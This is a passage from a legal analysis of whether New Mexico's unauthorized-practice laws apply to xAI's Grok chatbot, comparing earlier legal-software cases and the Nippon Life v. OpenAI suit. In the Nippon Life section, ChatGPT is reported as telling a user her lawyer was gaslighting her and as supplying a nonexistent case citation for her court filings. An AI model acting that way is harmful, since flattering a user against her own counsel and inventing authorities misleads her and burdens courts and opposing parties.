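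A private person who loses money or property because of unauthorized practice can sue under *Section 36-2-28.1* (2011) of the New Mexico Statutes. They can recover the loss or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus anything they paid the violator. If the violator acted willfully, the court may award up to three times the loss or $3,000, whichever is greater. Suppose the tenant gives up a good claim to her $900 because Grok wrongly told her she had none. If she proved that Grok's answer was unauthorized practice and cost her the money, she would get $1,000, or up to $3,000 if the violation was willful. She would also recover her attorney's fees, without which few lawyers would take a case this small.

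People other than the person Grok advised might also be able to sue. In *Salas*, the Supreme Court let the credit union's members sue because the statute gives that right to "a person who suffers a loss" and doesn't require that person to be the client. On that reading, a landlord who spends $2,000 defending a hopeless claim that Grok advised his tenant to bring could try to recover the money from xAI. No New Mexico court has considered such a case, and the landlord would have trouble proving that the tenant wouldn't have sued without that advice.

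### The person who asks

All of these remedies apply to whoever supplies the legal service. Asking a question about your rights doesn't break any New Mexico licensing law, whoever answers it. Using the answer in your own case doesn't either, since the Supreme Court repeated in *Salas* that representing yourself isn't practicing law. A court would be unlikely to treat the tenant as an accomplice to the bad advice she received.

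Users take a risk when they act for somebody else. A woman who owns a hardware store with forty other shareholders can ask Grok how to collect a customer's debt to the company. If she then files the lawsuit herself in the company's name, she is probably practicing law, because only a lawyer can represent a corporation in court. (Magistrate courts make an exception for companies with one owner or a close-knit group of owners.) A father who sues on behalf of his young son has a similar problem. In both cases the violation is appearing for another party, whether or not they used Grok.

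### The gap in the state's claim

Sections 36-2-28.1 and 36-2-28.2 both apply to unauthorized practice "in violation of Section 36-2-27". This is a difficulty for Torrez because, apart from its clause on holding oneself out as a lawyer, section 36-2-27 is about court cases, and Grok answers people on their phones. xAI can concede that the Supreme Court forbids nonlawyers to give certain advice and still argue that the Legislature never attached a civil penalty to it. A 2005 bill, House Bill 166, would have rewritten section 36-2-27 to cover advice about a person's rights, but it did not become law.

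Torrez would start his reply with *Salas*, where the credit union similarly argued that its employees couldn't have violated section 36-2-27 because they had appeared in magistrate courts, which the section exempts. The court answered that the constitution gives it exclusive power to regulate the practice of law, and that it reads the section together with its own rules. It presumed that the Legislature knew this when it created the civil remedies, since *Norvell* was by then almost forty years old. It concluded that the Legislature meant the remedies to cover violations of section 36-2-27 "as construed and limited by this Court's rules".

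Rule 24-101, one of those rules, forbids unlicensed people from practicing law anywhere in the state. Torrez can add that the Legislature presumably also knew about *Guardian Abstract*, the 1978 decision that upheld a ban on legal advice in a title company's offices.

*Salas* doesn't fully support Torrez's argument, though. The credit union's employees had filed lawsuits, which is conduct that section 36-2-27 covers, and the court's rules only removed an exception. Torrez needs the rules to add a category of conduct that the section never mentions, and "limited" is an odd word for an addition. The court also said that its rules don't themselves give anyone a private right to sue, so a violation of Rule 24-101 is not enough unless it also violates section 36-2-27.

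The state may not need section 36-2-28.2 to get an injunction. Courts issued the injunctions in *Norvell* and *Guardian Abstract* decades before that statute existed, and the Supreme Court regards control over the practice of law as an inherent judicial power. A judge who concludes that Grok gives the kind of advice *Guardian Abstract* reserves for lawyers could probably order it to stop on that basis.

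The $5,000 penalty, by contrast, exists only by statute. The Supreme Court's own rules allow a smaller fine of $250 to $1,000 per incident. The court can impose it if its Disciplinary Board brings a case there against "a person or entity" and shows that unauthorized practice more likely than not occurred. Torrez has sued in the district court instead.

The New Mexico Supreme Court would probably agree with Torrez that section 36-2-27 covers out-of-court advice. Otherwise the State Bar could not seek a statutory penalty against an unlicensed adviser who never goes to court and never claims to be a lawyer, a description that roughly fits the title company it sued in the 1970s. But xAI has the better argument on the text, and a trial judge could reasonably accept it.

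### How the penalties could add up

According to press reports, the $5,000 penalty in the complaint is for willful violations of the Unfair Practices Act. Section 36-2-28.2 has a separate penalty of up to $5,000 that doesn't require the state to prove the violation was willful, but the reports don't mention a request for it.

Legal advice could still lead to penalties under the Unfair Practices Act. The Supreme Court held in *Salas* that the credit union may have violated that Act by falsely representing that its employees could practice law. The Act also covers leaving out an important fact if doing so tends to deceive. Torrez could argue that dropping Grok's disclaimers was such an omission. The state would have to show that the company knew, or with reasonable care would have known, that this was misleading, and that the omission was connected with a sale of goods or services. The connection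 with a sale is easier to show for subscribers than for free users.

The March 2026 verdict against Meta shows how a jury may count violations. Jurors found 37,500 violations under each of two provisions of the Act, for a total of 75,000 and a penalty of $375 million. A juror quoted by the business site Quartz said 37,500 was the panel's estimate of how many New Mexico teenagers Meta may have affected; the jury did not count individual false statements. The legal news service MLex noted that applying the same number to the second provision doubled the fine. The state had wanted the jury to count all 208,000 of Meta's monthly teenage users in New Mexico, which would have produced a penalty of about $2 billion.

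In October 2026, a jury in a second case, about what Facebook had told users on privacy and other subjects, found almost 43.9 million violations. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that Judge Francis Mathew, who had earlier dismissed the *Salas* case, held that the full $5,000 was justified for each violation. The total came to nearly $219.5 billion, which Mathew then cut to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta had argued that a massive penalty would violate the state and federal bans on excessive fines, and had asked for no more than $3.45 billion. Torrez expects Meta to appeal, and it's hard to say how much of the penalty calculation a higher court would uphold.

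Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20,000 New Mexicans have each received unlawful legal advice from Grok five times. Section 36-2-28.2 doesn't define a violation, so the maximum penalty depends heavily on what the judge counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum at $5,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offering the service at all | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each user advised | 20,000 | $100 million |
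| Each answer | 100,000 | $500 million |

At the $570 per answer that Mathew settled on, the 100,000 answers would cost $57 million. A judge may also impose much less than the maximum, or nothing.

Violations would be harder to count than they were in the case against Meta. Torrez told Hendrix (2026), in *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case*, that under the consumer-protection statute he doesn't have to show that a product feature harmed a particular person. The state could base that case on what Meta had told the whole market. Grok's legal answers differ from one another, and *Guardian Abstract* allows laymen to answer easy legal questions. To get a penalty for each unlawful answer, the state would have to sort thousands of conversations, separating, for example, tenants who asked about a deadline from tenants who asked what to sue for. It might estimate the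 number from a sample, but xAI would dispute every category.

In the first Meta case, the judge added $567 million to repair the harm under the state's public nuisance claim, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). That amount didn't depend on counting. The Grok suit also includes a nuisance claim, but the suit's reported allegations are mostly about images, and the state would need evidence that the legal answers caused harm to recover the cost of repairing it.

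### The medical half of the claim

Frieth's premise holds for medicine. The Medical Practice Act treats offering to diagnose or treat another person's illness by any means as the practice of medicine. In a cease-and-desist letter, the New Mexico Medical Board (2021) warned that practicing without a license, or attempting to, "can be prosecuted as a fourth degree felony". That is the state's lowest grade of felony, but it can carry a prison sentence.

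Prosecutors do bring criminal charges for unlicensed practice. The New Mexico Department of Justice, which Torrez heads, has announced charges against a former state police officer for practicing medicine without a license, Medicaid fraud and identity theft. That case differs greatly from a chatbot answering a question about a rash, because it accuses a person and includes allegations of dishonesty that would be serious even without the licensing charge.

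The definition of medical practice is easier for the state to use than section 36-2-27 because it has no equivalent of that section's courtroom language. Torrez therefore doesn't need an inherent judicial power to reach advice that someone reads at home. If a user uploads a photograph of a mole and Grok replies that it is probably melanoma, the reply looks like a diagnosis, whereas a general list of melanoma's warning signs does not. Musk also encouraged people to submit their own X-rays and MRI scans, which is more relevant to the medical half of the claim than to the legal half.

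Frieth's objection concerned people asking about their rights, but the felony doesn't apply to those questions. The objection would have been more accurate if it had concerned people asking what is medically wrong with them. A felony case would also need a defendant whom the statute covers, and Torrez has filed only a civil suit.

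## How courts have treated software that gives legal help

*Norvell* and *Guardian Abstract* concerned people working with paper, but courts elsewhere have been ruling on legal software since the 1990s. None of their decisions binds a New Mexico judge. Both sides will probably cite them, though they may give each side less support than it hoped for. A legislature undid one of the main rulings within months, the parties settled another case before trial, and the ruling that survived an appeal has a footnote limiting it to its facts.

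### Books and blank forms

The judges in these cases started from an older rule about books. Norman Dacey, who had worked in estate planning for thirty-five years but had no law degree, wrote a best seller called *How to Avoid Probate*, about keeping an inheritance out of the courts. A New York lawyers' association tried to have it banned. The attempt failed in 1967, when the state's highest court adopted a dissenting opinion from the court below (Fischer 2000, *Policing the Self-Help Legal Market*). Under that opinion, practicing law means advising particular clients, so publishing a book doesn't count.

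*Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (2011) summarizes two 1978 cases that distinguish publishing legal material from practicing law. In the first, Marilyn Brumbaugh ran a typing service in Florida for people who wanted a divorce. The Florida Supreme Court let her sell sample forms and printed explanations to the public, and type up forms that her customers had completed. She could not tell customers what remedies they had, help them fill in the forms, or correct their mistakes. She had never claimed to be a lawyer, but her customers relied on her to get the papers right. Missouri's Supreme Court then allowed the sale of divorce kits, which contained forms and instructions, as long as the sellers gave no "personal advice as to legal remedies".

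A pamphlet about security deposits is allowed, however detailed, because every reader gets the same text and has to apply it to her own situation. Legal problems arise when someone else applies it for her.

The drawback of this rule is that people are bad at filling in forms. Fischer cites a 1993 pilot study of fill-in wills that four states had officially approved. Fewer than thirty percent of the participants completed the form without an error, and nearly a quarter of the wills were partly invalid. In Florida, a helper who corrected those mistakes would have broken the law.

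Texas was stricter than most states. In 1992 a Texas appeals court held that even a self-help manual on wills was the unauthorized practice of law, though the author had given up the free-speech argument that might have won the case. Courts have tried to write a general definition of unauthorized practice, but *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, as saying that none of these attempts "seems adequately to describe the line".

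This rule is hard to apply to software because a publisher sells identical copies to everyone, as with a book, but each user gets different results. *State v. Despain* (1995) was an early example, in which the South Carolina Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who said she merely let paying customers use a computer program that prepared court documents. The court ordered her to stop, but added in a footnote that selling software "simply containing blank legal forms" is not practicing law.

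### Quicken Family Lawyer

Quicken Family Lawyer was a program for home computers with more than a hundred legal forms. It asked questions to work out which estate-planning and health-care documents the user needed. Its publisher, Parsons Technology, promised that it would "interview you in a logical order, tailoring documents to your situation", and said on the packaging that expert attorneys had developed and reviewed it. A Texas committee that pursues the unauthorized practice of law sued Parsons.

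In January 1999, Barefoot Sanders, a federal judge in Texas, ruled for the committee and banned the program from sale in the state. The Texas statute covered any service requiring "legal skill or knowledge", almost the same wording as the broadest of Stephenson's six signs in *Norvell*. Sanders accepted that perhaps no single feature of the program amounted to practicing law, but he found that the program as a whole went beyond a book of sample forms with instructions. According to Fischer, Sanders also thought the claims on the box created "an air of reliability" that would mislead people into trusting the documents.

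The program had a disclaimer telling users that it could not decide which forms were best for them, though the publisher's advertising suggested that it could. Sanders gave the disclaimer little weight because it wasn't on the packaging and returning users would see it only if they selected it from the help menu.

Sanders told Parsons to take the matter to the legislature if it didn't like the ruling, and Parsons did. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) records the arguments over the resulting bill. Supporters said there were no documented consumer complaints about self-help materials, while complaints about licensed attorneys were common. Opponents worried about "cyber lawyers", interactive videos in which a lawyer or an actor questioned the user and then gave an opinion on the user's own problem. They thought a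 video like that should need a license if a live lawyer did. The dispute over Grok, twenty-seven years later, is about much the same issue.

The bill passed, and since then selling or distributing software has not counted as practicing law in Texas if the product "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. The change took effect immediately, and on 29 June 1999, in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.*, the Fifth Circuit canceled the injunction and sent the case back. The court did not say whether Sanders had read the old statute correctly. Torrez can still quote Sanders's reasoning, but it comes from a canceled judgment under a definition that Texas has since narrowed.

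Section 36-2-27 has no exemption for software like the one in Texas, so xAI can't rely on one in New Mexico. xAI might not qualify for the Texas exemption either, because it requires a prominent warning and New Mexico alleges that Grok has largely dropped its warnings.

### Reynoso and the bankruptcy website

In January 2002, Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for sixty days' access to the website Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. He typed in his debts, income and property, and the site produced a complete set of bankruptcy forms for him to print and file. The site's owner, Henry Ihejirika, was not a lawyer. When Reynoso met his creditors, the trustee handling his case noticed errors in the forms and asked how he had prepared them.

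Ihejirika's company argued that it only owned a program that customers used to prepare their own papers. Fletcher (2007), in *In re Reynoso*, rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The software reworded Reynoso's answers and determined where they went on the forms, rather than just copying them. The company had therefore prepared the documents, even though Reynoso pressed the print button and never met anyone from the company.

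That made the company a "bankruptcy petition preparer", a business that federal law allows to type bankruptcy forms for a fee. Whether it had also practiced law depended on California's rules, and the main problem was exemptions, which let a bankrupt person keep property that would otherwise go to creditors. Someone who claims the wrong exemptions can lose property he was entitled to keep. Reynoso's forms claimed an exemption under a section of California's Code of Civil Procedure that the software, not Reynoso, had chosen and entered.

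Ziinet chose the debtor's exemptions itself, whereas a blank form leaves that choice to the debtor and a typist only copies it down. Fletcher cited an earlier ruling that choosing an exemption for someone takes legal judgment, even if the person choosing explains nothing. A program can therefore give legal advice without writing anything that sounds like advice. Easley had set a similar limit when he let a title company's employees fill in a deed but not decide which deed to use.

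The company also weakened its case by advertising services comparable to those of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer" and describing Ziinet as an expert system that "knows the law". Fletcher concluded that the company had offered "personalized—albeit automated—counsel", and that this was the unauthorized practice of law. The court upheld fines and a permanent ban on preparing bankruptcy petitions in the Northern District of California. It also left in place an order to refund a year's worth of customers there.

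This is the most useful software case for Torrez, because an appeals court held that automated advice can be the practice of law. But the facts were unusually bad for the company. Its site sold access to a "Vault" of loopholes and "stealth techniques", and its software inserted a statement that nobody had helped Reynoso, which he signed under penalty of perjury. The bankruptcy court thought the service was worth almost nothing. Donovan's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* describes an earlier case about the same site, in which the company admitted practicing law without a license. In the last footnote of the appeals court's opinion, Fletcher expressed "no view as to whether software alone" or other types of programs would be practicing law.

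Techdirt's *Website Busted For Not Having A Law License* (2007) complained that the offense was running the service at all, so an excellent site would be just as illegal. That is correct, and the same is true of the claim against Grok. The site in the article was so poor that its case was never going to persuade a judge to worry about banning good ones.

### Janson v. LegalZoom

Customers in Missouri sued LegalZoom, arguing that the company had no right to charge for preparing their documents. They did not allege any flaw in the documents and had never thought they were getting legal advice.

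LegalZoom's website offered blank forms to download, which nobody objected to, and a service that produced finished documents. A customer who wanted a will answered an online questionnaire, which skipped the questions about children if she said she had none. It occasionally gave hints, such as that most people had answered yes to a question about protecting the person who would carry out the will. An employee checked her answers for spelling and consistency and contacted her if something looked wrong. The software then put the answers into a template written by lawyers and removed the parts that didn't apply. After another check for formatting problems, an employee printed the will and mailed it to the customer, who first saw it when it arrived. Todd Janson paid $121.95 for his will.

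The plaintiffs said that LegalZoom "prepares customized legal documents", while the company said that it provided a platform for customers to "create their own legal documents". Parloff (2011) wondered in *Can Software Practice Law* whether the two descriptions really differed.

Judge Laughrey thought LegalZoom's service differed from a divorce kit. People who buy a kit have to read the instructions, choose the provisions that fit, and write them in, and they know they're responsible for getting them right. LegalZoom's customers answered some questions and then, in the words of the company's advertisement, "LegalZoom takes over". The kit is a product, but completing the document for the customer is a service that a company without a law license can't charge for in Missouri.

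If the tenant in Albuquerque downloads a court's complaint form and works out for herself what to write about her $900, she has obtained a form, but Grok has prepared a document for her if it asks what happened and gives her a finished complaint.

LegalZoom argued that its customers completed the documents themselves, but Laughrey gave two reasons for concluding that the company prepared them. First, employees checked customers' answers and the documents' layout. This reason is weak on its own, because LegalZoom could have avoided it by ending the checks and sending customers worse documents. Second, an employee had built the questionnaire from Missouri law. Laughrey saw "little or no difference" between that and a lawyer interviewing a client and then writing the document.

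LegalZoom asked to win without a trial, and Laughrey refused, except on patent and trademark applications, where federal law overrides the state's. A jury could still have sided with the company. Ten days later, the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, according to Schindler's *Skirting the Ethical Line* (2012). Under the proposed terms, LegalZoom would compensate its Missouri customers and stay in business there, according to ABA Journal's *LegalZoom Can Continue to Offer Documents in Missouri Under Proposed Settlement*.

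South Carolina reached the opposite result in 2014. The state's Supreme Court had appointed a judge, Clifton Newman, to investigate, and he found that LegalZoom gave no legal advice. Simple Justice's *The Total Absence of “Judgment and Discretion”* (2014) quotes his explanation that the software recorded word for word what customers typed, used no "judgment or discretion", and worked like a "mail merge" program, which puts names and addresses into form letters. The Supreme Court adopted his recommendation in an order that LawSites (2014) describes as two paragraphs long.

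That ruling also deserves some caution because the parties had already settled and wanted the court's approval, so nobody was left to argue that Newman was wrong. If the product worked the same way in both states, the comparison with mail merge also leaves out the branching questions and deleted clauses that Laughrey described.

Even so, it is probably the best ruling a legal software company has had, but xAI can hardly use it. Grok assesses what the tenant types about the carpet and gives her information she didn't have, rather than just recording her words and returning them. If software is legally safe because it uses no judgment, a chatbot that reasons about her case is at legal risk.

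### DoNotPay

Washington State's attorney general settled with LegalZoom in 2010 on terms that went beyond licensing. LegalZoom had to stop giving individualized advice about its forms. It also had to have a Washington lawyer review its estate-planning forms and disclose that it wasn't a law firm whenever it compared its prices with attorneys' fees. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, later acted against a self-described robot lawyer solely over its advertising.

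DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which it said could draft "ironclad" demand letters, prepare complaints for small claims court and appeal parking tickets. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC charged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check its quality (FTC, 2025). The company settled without admitting or denying the charges. The final order, from January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the case.

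The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has competent and reliable evidence that this is true. It doesn't require the company to get a license or stop answering questions. The order's first example of such a claim is that the service applies the law to "subscribers' particular legal and factual situations". That is legal advice, which state licensing rules restrict, but the FTC was prepared to let DoNotPay advertise it if the company could prove that it worked.

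Frieth's objection has almost no force against this approach, because people can still get answers about their rights when a company has to stop exaggerating. A company whose service really is excellent can still say so, but the licensing theory can't be used to distinguish that company from one that exaggerates.

The weakness of a false-advertising case is that it depends on the company having made a claim. If a chatbot gives a tenant a confident wrong answer and its maker has never promised anything about legal questions, there may be no false advertisement to challenge. DoNotPay's settlement also doesn't show how a court would have ruled, and it doesn't protect the company from a state that sues over the missing license.

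Torrez could take the FTC's approach under the Unfair Practices Act, but he would need statements about how well Grok handles legal questions. Musk's 2024 post is little help because it praised Grok's accuracy only on medical images. Unless the complaint contains more relevant statements, the FTC's approach would work better for the medical half of the claim than for the legal half.

### Where a general chatbot fits

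The same few features keep coming up in the three licensing cases:

| | Quicken Family Lawyer | Ziinet | LegalZoom's document service | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | Fitted forms to the user's answers | Reworded answers and placed them on forms | Filled a template and cut what didn't apply | Fits its reply to anything the user mentions |
| Choosing for the user | Suggested suitable documents | Picked exemptions and schedules | Picked clauses, and some government forms | Recommends a course of action if asked |
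| Claims of expertise | "Expert attorneys" on the box | "Knows the law" | "Takes over", but "isn't a law firm" | Depends on the company's statements and the chatbot's replies |
| Payment | Sold as a product | $219 | $121.95 for a will | Free or by subscription |
| Human involvement | Attorneys reviewed it before sale, according to the box | No personal contact needed | Staff checked and mailed documents | Normally nobody reads the reply |

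Grok's ability to tailor its answers to a user's situation counts heavily against xAI. LegalZoom could adjust a will only in ways that someone had planned for. But a tenant can tell Grok about a burn by the door, upload a photograph, and mention that the landlord is her uncle, and each detail can change the answer.

Whether Grok chooses a claim for a user depends on what she asks. If she asks what to sue for and Grok names one claim, it has chosen for her, as Ziinet chose Reynoso's exemptions. Grok can also explain its choice, which helps her judge whether it is right. Reynoso got a section number and had no way to tell. The explanation may not help xAI, because it is still advice, and Florida forbade Brumbaugh to advise customers on their remedies at all.

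xAI is in a better position on expertise than any of the three companies. People bought Quicken Family Lawyer or went to Ziinet because they wanted legal help, which both products were advertised as providing. Grok also does tasks unrelated to law, such as writing birthday poems. A judge who considered the product as a whole, as Sanders did, would have trouble calling Grok a legal service.

Payment mattered in *Reynoso* and *Janson* partly because the federal definition of a petition preparer requires compensation and Missouri's definition of "law business" requires "valuable consideration". New Mexico's test probably doesn't make payment essential, so having free users would help xAI's defense less there than in Missouri.

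Judges have disagreed about how much human involvement matters. Laughrey's point about the proofreaders helps xAI, because nobody there checks a tenant's complaint before she gets it. Fletcher, however, did not rely on human contact in finding that Ziinet had practiced law. His view makes more sense, because a tenant who relies on a bad answer is no better protected when no employee has seen it.

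### Where the comparison fails

All three programs followed preset paths for a limited set of documents. Steven Gillers, a professor of legal ethics, called such work "cookie-cutter tasks" in Time's *A Legal Press in Texas* (1998). In Missouri, any two LegalZoom customers who chose the same document and gave the same answers got identical results. A lawyer could therefore review the template before anyone used it, as Washington required. A court that objected to one feature could also order the company to remove it. Ziinet, for example, could have stopped picking exemptions and continued printing forms.

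A chatbot has no template to review, so two tenants who describe the same problem may get different replies that no lawyer has seen beforehand. The program also has no separate part for legal advice that a court could order the company to remove, because the same system gives the deadline for returning a deposit and tells a tenant whether her landlord owes her money.

The programs in these cases also mostly produced documents, so the courts had to decide whether producing a document was like giving advice. That step is often unnecessary with a chatbot. When the tenant asks whether she should sue and Grok says yes, it has given her personal advice about a legal remedy. Sellers of divorce kits had to avoid giving such advice even in states that let them do nearly everything else.

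Laughrey's reasoning about programming is harder to apply to Grok. She could point to an employee who had turned Missouri law into a list of questions and treat the finished will as that person's work. Nobody at xAI wrote down what Grok should tell a tenant about an eight-year-old carpet. The model produces its answer from patterns it learned in training, and its developers may not know what that answer will be. If practicing law requires a person who did the legal work, the state has to identify that person, a problem that the insurer Nippon Life also faces in its suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

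## Whether a chatbot's maker can be the one practicing law

The state has to say who is practicing law when Grok tells the tenant in Albuquerque that her landlord owes her $900, since nobody at xAI has read her question. It could be Grok, xAI, or nobody, if the tenant is only acting for herself with the help of a tool. When an employee of Guardian Abstract advised a customer about a deed, nobody doubted who had given the advice or that the company was responsible for its staff.

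A case about ChatGPT, pending in federal court in Chicago since March 2026, raises the same question. Its facts are much more detailed than any reported about Grok.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, a subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued the two companies behind ChatGPT, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, on 4 March 2026. The account that follows comes from its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) and gives only its side.

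Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which had a group disability policy with Nippon Life. Some reports wrongly describe her as a former employee of the insurer. In 2019 she claimed benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Dela Torre received a payment, gave up every claim connected with the policy, and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which means she could not bring the case again.

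A year later she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement was based on errors and she wanted to reopen it. Probst replied on 7 January 2025 that she couldn't because she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and that his letter dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. She fired her lawyers and continued without one, using ChatGPT.

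She described the settlement to ChatGPT and asked how to undo it. It proposed a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal judge reopen a finished case for a few specific reasons. The grounds were that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had learned some of the terms only afterwards. The pressure claim relied on a part of the rule that covers misconduct by the opposing party, so it had little chance. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the lawsuit. By then she had begun a second suit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it.

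The insurer complains mainly about the number of filings. In the first case, Dela Torre followed her motion to reopen with 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. In the second, she filed 44 motions, memoranda and similar requests, and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One document appears on both of those lists, so the two cases total 87 filings, not counting the motion to reopen or the complaints. In one filing, she demanded medical proof from an injured lawyer for Nippon Life who had asked for more time, although the judge had already granted it.

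Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of these papers. It points to their phrasing and to small icons, including a pair of scales, that also appear in ChatGPT's replies. Its best evidence is a citation to *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 federal decision on arbitration. No such decision exists at that citation, but ChatGPT gave the same year, volume and page when someone asked it about the case. The complaint identifies no other invented citations.

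The insurer makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement;
- it aided her abuse of the court's procedures, which she was using for revenge;
- it practiced law without a license, contrary to Illinois's Attorney Act.

Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants court orders that OpenAI stop practicing law in Illinois and stop giving Dela Torre legal assistance.

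The insurer's own dates weaken the contract claim. On 3 January, Dela Torre told Probst that she wanted to reopen the case, four days before the first use of ChatGPT that the complaint describes. ChatGPT gave her a way to do what she already wanted to do. The licensing claim doesn't have this weakness, because an unlicensed adviser breaks the rule whether or not the client had already made up her mind.

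### "ChatGPT is not a lawyer"

OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. It argued that a chatbot isn't a person and that ChatGPT doesn't possess or apply any "legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments she made.

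The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) set out both sides' arguments, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

"Not a lawyer" is no defense for OpenAI, because the offense is practicing law without a license. OpenAI has to argue that no person performed a legal service, because ChatGPT isn't a person and OpenAI, which the law does treat as a person, only supplied ChatGPT.

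The remark about knowledge and skill adds less than it seems to. Stephenson's list in *Norvell* includes services that *require* legal knowledge, and Easley's test in *Guardian Abstract* depends on whether the *question* is difficult. Both describe the work, not what the person doing it knows. If ignorance were a defense, it would excuse advisers who know no law and guess, and licensing exists to stop them. Kalish cites an 1841 Illinois case about a court paper signed by an unlicensed agent, where the judges said the licensing act protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

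Kalish also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice" and then describing it as a predictor of words. That criticism is a little unfair, because OpenAI can consistently say that a chatbot, like a law book, helps people without knowing anything. But unlike a book, a chatbot can respond to a letter the user received from her lawyer, which weakens the comparison.

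### Work that a machine could do

OpenAI's position has some support in *Lola v. Skadden*, a 2015 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. David Lola, a lawyer, reviewed documents in North Carolina for the law firm Skadden through a staffing agency. He wanted overtime pay, which federal law doesn't guarantee to lawyers who are practicing law. Lola said he hadn't been practicing law, because his work was to look for set search terms and sort documents into categories that other people had chosen.

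The court let his suit continue. Both sides had agreed at the hearing that someone reviewing documents isn't practicing law if a machine could do the task entirely, and the judges thought that Lola had described such a task. A chatbot company could build on this:

1. Work that a machine could do entirely is not the practice of law.
2. Grok answered the tenant without any human help.
3. So answering her was not the practice of law.

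The first premise is too weak to support that conclusion. The parties conceded it, so the judges never had to test it against a hard case, and they ruled by summary order, which doesn't bind later courts. The ruling also applied North Carolina law. More importantly, in 2015 "a machine could do it" meant that a task took no legal judgment. Read literally today, the premise would let a disbarred lawyer sell advice about wills because a chatbot could have given the same advice. Every improvement in software would then shrink the lawyers' monopoly, opening more legal work to unlicensed people as well as to machines. Some people would welcome that, but *Lola* was a dispute over overtime pay, and the judges weren't deciding whether to narrow the monopoly.

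The Ziinet case also points the other way, since Fletcher had no difficulty in calling automated counsel the practice of law.

### Grok as the one practicing

Nippon Life's complaint is inconsistent about who practiced law. In its final claim, the insurer says that "ChatGPT engaged in the practice of law" and then concludes that OpenAI is guilty. It doesn't explain there why ChatGPT's conduct would count as OpenAI practicing law, and OpenAI disputes that it does.

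The case for treating the program as the practitioner is that practicing law means doing certain things for people, and the program does them. Pierga (2026) argues along these lines in *GPT, Esquire*, drawing on *Togstad*, a Minnesota malpractice case in which a lawyer-client relationship arose because someone sought and received legal advice from an attorney in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. ChatGPT assessed Dela Torre's own situation and she relied on the result, so Pierga thinks a person who did what ChatGPT did would probably have been practicing law illegally.

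That seems right about the human being. But *Togstad* determines when an attorney owes duties to someone, so it presupposes an attorney. It can show that the help was the kind lawyers give, but not that software can break a licensing rule. Grok has no money to pay a penalty and can't apply for a license. If a judge ordered Grok to stop, someone at xAI would have to carry out the order. The state would gain nothing by accusing the program, and as far as press reports show, it has sued only Musk and his companies.

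New Mexico's penalty for aiding or abetting doesn't solve this problem, because it requires someone else to have practiced unlawfully. If Grok can't practice law and the tenant is representing herself, there is no unlawful practice for xAI to abet. The theory would work for the woman who files her hardware company's lawsuit herself, because she is practicing unlawfully, but the state would probably have to show that xAI knew something about what she was doing.

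### The tenant as the one acting for herself

Nobody disputes that people may conduct their own cases and use books, forms and search engines to do it. In OpenAI's preferred account, a chatbot is one more such tool, so the user is the only person doing legal work.

Courts hold users responsible for what they file. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and that a litigant in Michigan had to pay $2,900. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, did not penalize a man it suspected of citing invented cases, but said that people without lawyers must still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of self-represented litigants' filings.

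But a user's responsibility for her own papers doesn't remove the responsibility of anyone who helps with them. If Dela Torre had taken Probst's letter to an unlicensed friend who gave the same advice and drafted the same motions, Kalish thinks the case against the friend would be clear. New Mexico would be more lenient with a friend who did it once and without pay. Dela Torre would have had the same right to represent herself. Reynoso also printed his own bankruptcy forms, and the company behind the website still lost.

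OpenAI's argument therefore also depends on a chatbot being like a book, and that comparison gets weaker as chatbots do more. xAI says in its consumer terms that Grok may take "autonomous actions on your behalf", including sending messages. If Grok emails the landlord to demand the tenant's $900 and answers his reply, it is negotiating for her, which a book cannot do. Easley's test covers acting on another person's behalf as well as advising.

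### xAI as the one practicing

The state's best argument runs as follows:

1. A company does whatever it arranges to have done for its customers, whether by employees or by machines.
2. xAI runs Grok on its own systems, decides how Grok should respond, and charges subscribers for it.
3. Some of Grok's answers are advice that only a lawyer may give.
4. So xAI gives that advice without a license.

The first premise is ordinary outside licensing law. If a bank's cash machine pays out too little, the bank has underpaid its customer, even though no teller was involved.

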